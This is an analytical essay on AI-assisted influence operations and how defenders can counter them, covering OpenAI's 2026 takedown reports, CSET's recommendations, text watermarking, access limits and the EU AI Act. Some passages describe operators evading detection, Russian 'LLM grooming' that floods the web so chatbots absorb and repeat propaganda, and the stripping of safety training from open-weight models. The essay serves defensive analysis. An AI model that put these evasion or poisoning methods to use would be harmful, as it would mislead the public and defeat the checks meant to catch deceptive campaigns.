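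OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) also describes influence-for-hire firms. The operators of one network probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and a work report they uploaded described testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. This is close to the prediction that automation would make existing tactics more efficient, except that the posts attracted almost no response.

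Automation has also changed reconnaissance, though less visibly. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, Indian political consultants described using AI for phone surveys and monitoring the media and public mood. Many of the uses in the study were persuasive without being deceptive, so a count of exposed deepfakes would miss them.

The predicted one-on-one chatbot has appeared most clearly in fraud. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where people and software continued the conversation and pressed them for money. Scammers may have adopted this tactic first because they can measure success in payments, while propagandists have no comparable way to know whether they have changed someone's mind.

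Researchers worry that the next step will be swarms of AI agents that run many accounts and coordinate among themselves with little supervision. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) considers the risks for Africa, and *IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-enabled campaigns at scale. A simulation can show that such a campaign is feasible, but not that anyone is running one. The operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 still depended heavily on people. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement called the largest one "cyber special operations". It had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it also used locally run Chinese models. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

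### Whether AI makes campaigns harder to find

The 2023 report gives good reason to expect that AI would help operators hide. It cites a fake Syrian news outlet run by Russian military intelligence, whose invented journalists were caught plagiarizing each other. Bot networks were often exposed because they posted the same text over and over, known as "copypasta". *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that repetition is useful to propagandists because people tend to believe a claim more after seeing it several times. A language model can repeat the claim in new words each time.

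DC Weekly shows how automation can help a campaign avoid detection but also leave evidence. Searches for its AI-written sentences found no matches, but notes left by the model exposed the method. Other campaigns left subtler signs, such as the near-identical templates that EEAS noticed across languages. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that AI personas express themselves very consistently, which helps to sustain a campaign but might also help investigators detect it. OpenAI caught operators removing em dashes from articles to disguise their origin, which in one case left garbled text on a Ghanaian news site.

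OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose Russian operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign in their social media comments that they were Russian. The institute's website, which they had not written with OpenAI's models, referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname in Germany, but no German or English writer would use the Russian word. The model could have fixed this, as the 2023 report predicted. But OpenAI found the institute because its operators used ChatGPT. A propagandist who runs an open-weight model avoids that risk, and the record leaves out any campaign that has stayed hidden.

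### Was writing ever the bottleneck?

Skeptics argue that propagandists were never short of text. At its height in 2016, the Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, and researchers still dispute whether they had much effect. DC Weekly filled its pages by copying. In the skeptics' view, attention is scarce, and AI increases the competition for it. The 2023 report acknowledged that longer and better text might bring diminishing returns if operations mostly aim short posts at people with little attention to spare.

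OpenAI's 2026 cases give the skeptics plenty of support. The company rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, where 1 means the activity stays on one platform and doesn't spread.

| Operation | Likely origin | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the alleged cult leader | Several countries, including Pakistan | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts; some articles in Argentine regional news | Low 4 |
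| Articles on African politics | Russia | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts linked to the Rybar network | Russia | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | High 3 |
| Data centers and tariffs (two campaigns) | China | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of several Telegram channels | Low 3 |

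The Rybar case, named after a pro-Russian network with a large following on Telegram, comes close to a natural experiment. An operator used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most successful came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful from one with 827. The first account had at least 700 times as many followers, and its tweet got over 2,600 times as many views. The difference in followers may not explain the whole gap in views, but it explains it better than AI does. The two highest-rated operations earned their ratings by getting articles into real news outlets. One used an invented academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 articles.

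The skeptics' case is strong on social media posts but weaker on how much more an operator can attempt when text is cheap to produce. If a false story has a 1% chance of spreading widely, a dozen stories give an 11% chance that at least one does, and a hundred give 63%. These figures are illustrative and assume that each story has an independent chance and that readers don't tire of them. Some of the false stories DC Weekly helped to spread did reach a wide audience. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated the claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Human operators seem to have crafted those stories carefully, while the mass of AI-rewritten news made the site look real. Judging AI by how persuasive each article is misses that purpose. After the BBC exposed the site, the campaign quickly put up several similar ones.

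In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI also argues that although the audience was small, the operators had built a credible-looking institution that they could expand. That is a claim about potential. Some of the work also needed no AI, since 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's site were copied from elsewhere.

View counts are also a poor measure of harassment, which needs to reach only its victim. The Chinese user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident into arguing on X, then filed thousands of reports against the replies to get the account restricted. X did restrict the account, though OpenAI could not confirm why. View counts are a better measure of the anti-Takaichi videos, which needed an audience and drew only single-digit views on YouTube.

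Chatbots may offer propagandists a way around the attention problem. EEAS suspects a Russian network, Portal Kombat, of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the internet with low-quality articles in many languages so that AI systems absorb the claims and repeat them, even if hardly anyone reads the articles. Russia may not be alone in trying this. The Guardian reported in August 2026, in an article cited in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, that Israel had set up and funded a fake American think tank that sought to game AI for propaganda. If the method works, the volume of text matters again, because the claims reach people who have asked a chatbot a question and are waiting for the answer.

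## Where defenders can intervene

In a May 2021 CSET report, Sedova and her co-authors advised defenders to target the infrastructure that spreads the messages, such as fake social media accounts, rather than try to detect machine-written text, because GPT-3's writing blended in too well with human writing. A fake account has a registration history, an internet address and links to other accounts, and a better language model does little to hide these.

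Early attempts to detect AI text supported this advice. In January 2023, OpenAI released a tool meant to recognize it. In the company's own tests, the tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July.

### The recommendations of December 2021

Part 2 of Sedova's series made nine recommendations and spread the work much more widely, with platforms getting the largest share. CSET asked them to keep operators and their proxies away from user data, to hinder reconnaissance, and to find, disrupt and report campaigns on platforms of any size. It also asked them to share threat information quickly, let vetted researchers audit their recommendation algorithms, and test new products for abuse before release, as security teams test software.

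The federal government's main job was to build an early warning system. Agencies would pool intelligence with companies, state and local governments and allied democracies to spot new AI techniques in time to respond. Congress was to remove obstacles to sharing threat information, examine influence-for-hire firms and discourage political candidates from using them. Government and industry were to agree on standards for detecting synthetic media and recording its origin.

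CSET told AI researchers to assume that operators would misuse anything released openly, and to weigh that risk before publishing. It said news organizations needed a procedure for covering disinformation without amplifying it. It also wanted school and adult education for the public, with extra help for communities that operators often target. It called "discerning humans on the receiving end of the message" the ultimate line of defense.

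A smaller proposal, that chatbots should carry a label, is now law in the European Union. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) limits this exception to cases where an average user would have almost no doubt. Companies that want to stay in business in Europe will probably comply, but a covert operator whose chatbot poses as a person has no reason to.

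### Four stages and four tests

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* identifies four stages at which defenders can intervene, based on what a propagandist needs in order to use a language model. The model has to exist, the propagandist needs access to it, the text has to reach people, and it has to influence them. The corresponding stages are model design and construction, model access, content dissemination, and belief formation. Unlike RICHDATA, which describes a whole campaign, these stages cover only the language model's part in one, starting before the model is built.

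Sedova and her co-authors then assess each option on four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether the option can be built, regardless of politics. Social feasibility depends on whether one institution could act alone, whether it has an incentive to, and whether existing law allows it. Downside risk covers harms such as censorship or bias, and impact is how far the option would reduce the threat if it worked. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet would have an enormous impact but is impossible. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less.

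| Stage | Option | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers make outputs more detectable | Technically hard, and developers must act together |
| Design | Developers make models more fact-sensitive | True but slanted text still serves propaganda |
| Design | Developers spread "radioactive" data online to mark future models' text | May not work for text; easy to circumvent |
| Design | Governments restrict the collection of training data | Needs strong political will |
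| Design | Governments control AI hardware | Could raise international tensions and hurt legitimate businesses |
| Access | Providers restrict how people use models | Needs coordination; hurts legitimate uses |
| Access | Providers adopt new norms for releasing models | Can't recall models already public |
| Access | Providers close security holes | Blocks only theft and tampering |
| Dissemination | Platforms and AI providers identify AI content together | Misses uncooperative platforms and encrypted channels |
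| Dissemination | Platforms require proof of personhood | Determined operators can get around the tests |
| Dissemination | Bodies that take public comments protect themselves | May discourage real people from commenting |
| Dissemination | Industry adopts provenance standards | Needs coordination on a very large scale |
| Belief | Institutions teach media literacy | May reduce trust in true content |
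| Belief | Developers offer AI tools to consumers | Tools may be biased, and users may rely on them too much |

The authors surveyed fourteen options but endorsed none, and they declined to sort them into those worth trying and those to ignore. They found that no option passed all four tests. They left out ways of changing what propagandists want to do, such as threats of retaliation.

Some defenses could backfire. A propagandist's fake account may seem more credible if it passes a proof-of-personhood check. A truthful model might also persuade better than one that often makes false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that models persuade best when told to use facts and evidence, which gives that worry some support.

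Defenders have relied heavily on operators' laziness, as public comment systems show. In 2017, internet providers funded 8.5 million fake comments to the US Federal Communications Commission opposing net neutrality, many of them under real customers' names. The comments followed one template with synonyms swapped, which made the coordination visible. A language model would remove that clue. Identity checks were already weak. At some agencies, as many as 30% of the people whose email addresses accompanied a comment told government auditors they hadn't written it.

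### Marking what models write

Researchers at Meta found they could recognize an image model's output after imperceptibly altering as little as 1% of its training data. The table calls such data "radioactive". Text has less room to hide a pattern, and in 2023 the authors still considered it an open question whether anyone could build reliably detectable language models.

A text watermark usually works by influencing word choice. Before each word, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half and nudges the model toward one of the halves. Watermarked text therefore contains more favored words than ordinary text, in which they make up about half.

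A human author would use 18 or more favored words in a 25-word post by chance about 2% of the time, so a platform that flagged every such post would wrongly flag about 20,000 of every million genuine posts. If investigators pool sixteen posts from one operation, each with 18 favored words, they have 288 favored words out of 400. Human authors would average about 200 and almost never reach 288 by chance. This fits the authors' expectation that single posts would stay unattributable while large batches might not.

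The social test is harder for watermarking to pass, because propagandists can switch to an unmarked model. Developers also have a commercial reason to wait for each other. OpenAI built a text watermark but held it back. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that, in a survey OpenAI commissioned, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival's did not. The downside risk is small as long as false alarms are rare, and the impact would be high if nearly every model carried a watermark.

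European law has changed the incentives. The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a software-readable form, and the European Commission says they must also supply a way to detect it. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. It now applies to old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

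A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That is much more coordination than defenders could count on in 2023, but the technical problem remains unsolved. The Commission has found no single technique that meets the law's standard and expects providers to combine several, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

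Marking remains weakest for text. Mondaq's *Code of practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that a draft of the code let providers use logs of their outputs where watermarks and metadata were unreliable. The guidelines exempt very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, along with source code and messages that only machines read. An ordinary social media post is none of these, so it seems to fall under the duty, although it is among the hardest things to mark. The duty covers text that AI agents publish but not their browser actions, so it wouldn't expose an agent that only clicks and follows accounts.

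Provenance standards have a similar gap. The best-known one, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, but text copied out of the file loses that record. Google supports the standard alongside its own watermark, SynthID, according to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Watermarks can also be avoided when the software that generates the text adds them, because someone running an open-weight model can switch that step off.

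### Limiting who can use a model

Developers can restrict access to their models by making users declare a purpose and cutting off those who depart from it, or by admitting only trusted institutions. They can cap the number of outputs, which would hinder a mass campaign more than one that needs only a few articles. They can also screen requests, as OpenAI did when it tried to block political images in DALL·E 2, or forbid customers from building apps that pass the public's text straight to the model.

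None of this needs new technology. Providers face a collective action problem, because everyone would be safer if all of them were strict, but each one gains customers by being lax. OpenAI, for example, originally reviewed each applicant's proposed use of GPT-3, then replaced the review with a faster, automated sign-up in 2021. Strictness also concentrates power in a few companies and shuts out people with good uses for a model.

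Even perfectly enforced safeguards at commercial providers would help only while their models were clearly better than those anyone can download. In 2023, OpenAI expected propagandists to turn to open-source models if companies restricted access to the best ones. Strong open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 from China, have since made that easier. NATO StratCom COE concluded that current governance of open models creates no meaningful barrier to removing their safety training.

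The earlier cost example suggests that a ban may cost an operator little. If checking costs 20 cents a post, switching from a model whose output is 80% usable to one whose output is 50% usable raises the cost of a usable post from 25 cents to 40, compared with $2 for one written by a person. Restrictions can still be useful because they make operators do more work and use less convenient tools, but on these numbers they don't give operators a reason to return to writing posts by hand.

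### Platforms and AI companies working together

A platform can see suspicious accounts but can't tell what wrote their posts. An AI provider can help because it sees what its users generate, though it doesn't know where the text ends up. In the scheme that the 2023 report describes, the provider stores its outputs and searches them for matches to suspect posts that the platform sends. A match can identify a customer, whose other outputs may lead the platform to accounts it had missed.

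Exact matching fails if the operator changes a few words, and looser matching produces more errors. A large campaign does give investigators more text to compare. The method doesn't work on encrypted channels and requires many separate agreements between companies, and a faulty match could get an innocent person's account flagged. Unlike strict access rules, though, it is hardly noticeable to honest customers, and operators can't be sure what the provider is looking for.

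In a looser version of this, AI companies now regularly ban accounts and publish threat reports that others can use. In August 2024, for instance, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, after an investigation that drew on information Microsoft had published. Bans disrupt operators who depend on ChatGPT but do less against those with a substitute, such as the Chinese operation that also ran local models.

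Platforms that stay outside these arrangements leave a larger gap. Klara Vlahčević Lisinski, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes Russian stories moving from X to Telegram within hours. X has duties under the EU's Digital Services Act as a very large platform, and regulators fined it €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. Telegram doesn't have that status, hasn't signed the EU's code on disinformation and offers users no way to report disinformation. When Telegram does block a sanctioned Russian channel, copies continue under altered names.

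### Teaching readers to judge

Media literacy programs are feasible because a school, charity or platform can start one alone, without new technology. They also work against propaganda written by people. In an experiment cited in the 2023 paper, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people short tips for spotting false news, then asked them to rate the accuracy of headlines. The tips widened the gap between ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among educated internet users in India, but had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Some of the American effect was still measurable weeks later.

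In the same experiment, people who read the tips also trusted mainstream headlines slightly less. That is an acceptable drawback if belief in false headlines falls much further, as it did here. The 2023 authors worried more about lessons on AI itself. People who learn that any account might be a bot may use this to dismiss whoever disagrees with them, and propagandists often want to create such distrust. Older lessons can also go out of date, because many teach people to look for repetitive posts, a mistake that language models avoid.

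Labels could cause similar trouble. In a study of Airbnb profiles, people trusted hosts less when they suspected AI had written the profile, but only if they knew they were looking at a mixture of human and AI text. Meta signed the EU code but warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*. The warning is plausible, though Meta has an interest in fewer rules.

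Vlahčević Lisinski trusts readers more than regulation. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, the ruling Fidesz party campaigned with AI-generated images, synthetic news anchors and fake endorsements, and it lost heavily. Vlahčević Lisinski credits independent media, fact-checkers and politicians who answered the claims in plain language. These tools clearly don't guarantee victory, but the result isn't proof that counter-speech caused the defeat, because voters were also judging a government that had been in power for sixteen years.

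### What became of the American institutions

CSET's proposed early warning system needed federal offices to collect intelligence on foreign campaigns and share it. In 2023, Sedova and her coauthors already found the American effort fractured, with no single agency clearly in charge. The government has since shut down much of that effort.

The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which coordinated work against foreign disinformation, shut in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse. Some of its staff moved to a smaller successor office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, one of the main channels through which the government had warned platforms about foreign accounts. In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts to the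 Foreign Malign Influence Center, which brought together the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

Outside government, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a partner in the 2023 report, had lost most of its staff by June 2024 after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the report, was among those who left. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its work on child safety would continue.

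AI companies and European institutions still issue warnings by publishing their investigations. But a company mostly sees the misuse of its own products, has no intelligence service, and doesn't have to tell a county election office what it finds.

### The free-speech dispute

The officials who closed these offices called much of the work censorship. Rubio accused the State Department's office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans, and Bondi's order cited the risk of "further weaponization". The First Amendment protects most false statements, so the government may not order a platform to delete them. The stronger argument behind the officials' slogans is that government may get the same result, without a law or a court, by pressuring a company it also regulates. Critics say the word "disinformation" makes this easier because officials can apply it to claims that are merely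 disputed and sometimes turn out to be right.

Critics also make this charge against academic researchers. During the 2020 election, the Stanford observatory and its partners reported posts, many of them by Americans, to platforms while also talking to government agencies.

Defenders of the work reply that telling a company about a post is itself protected speech, and that the platforms made their own decisions. The researchers' figures support the second point, since platforms labeled, removed or otherwise acted on about 35% of the links the 2020 project reported. The figures don't settle whether government officials ever did more than report posts. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued over that question, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing, so it never decided whether officials had violated the Constitution.

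CSET's advice from May 2021 lets platforms act against some campaigns without ruling on whether the posts are true. For example, a platform can remove a network for deceiving users about identity when its "Americans" are employees of a foreign contractor. The approach suits troll farms and bot networks, but it gives no guidance once real citizens repeat the story in good faith, which is what a successful campaign tries to bring about. CSET anticipated this problem in December 2021, when it listed the blurring line between foreign and domestic operations, and the conflict over protected speech, among the trends that could make AI-driven campaigns more dangerous.
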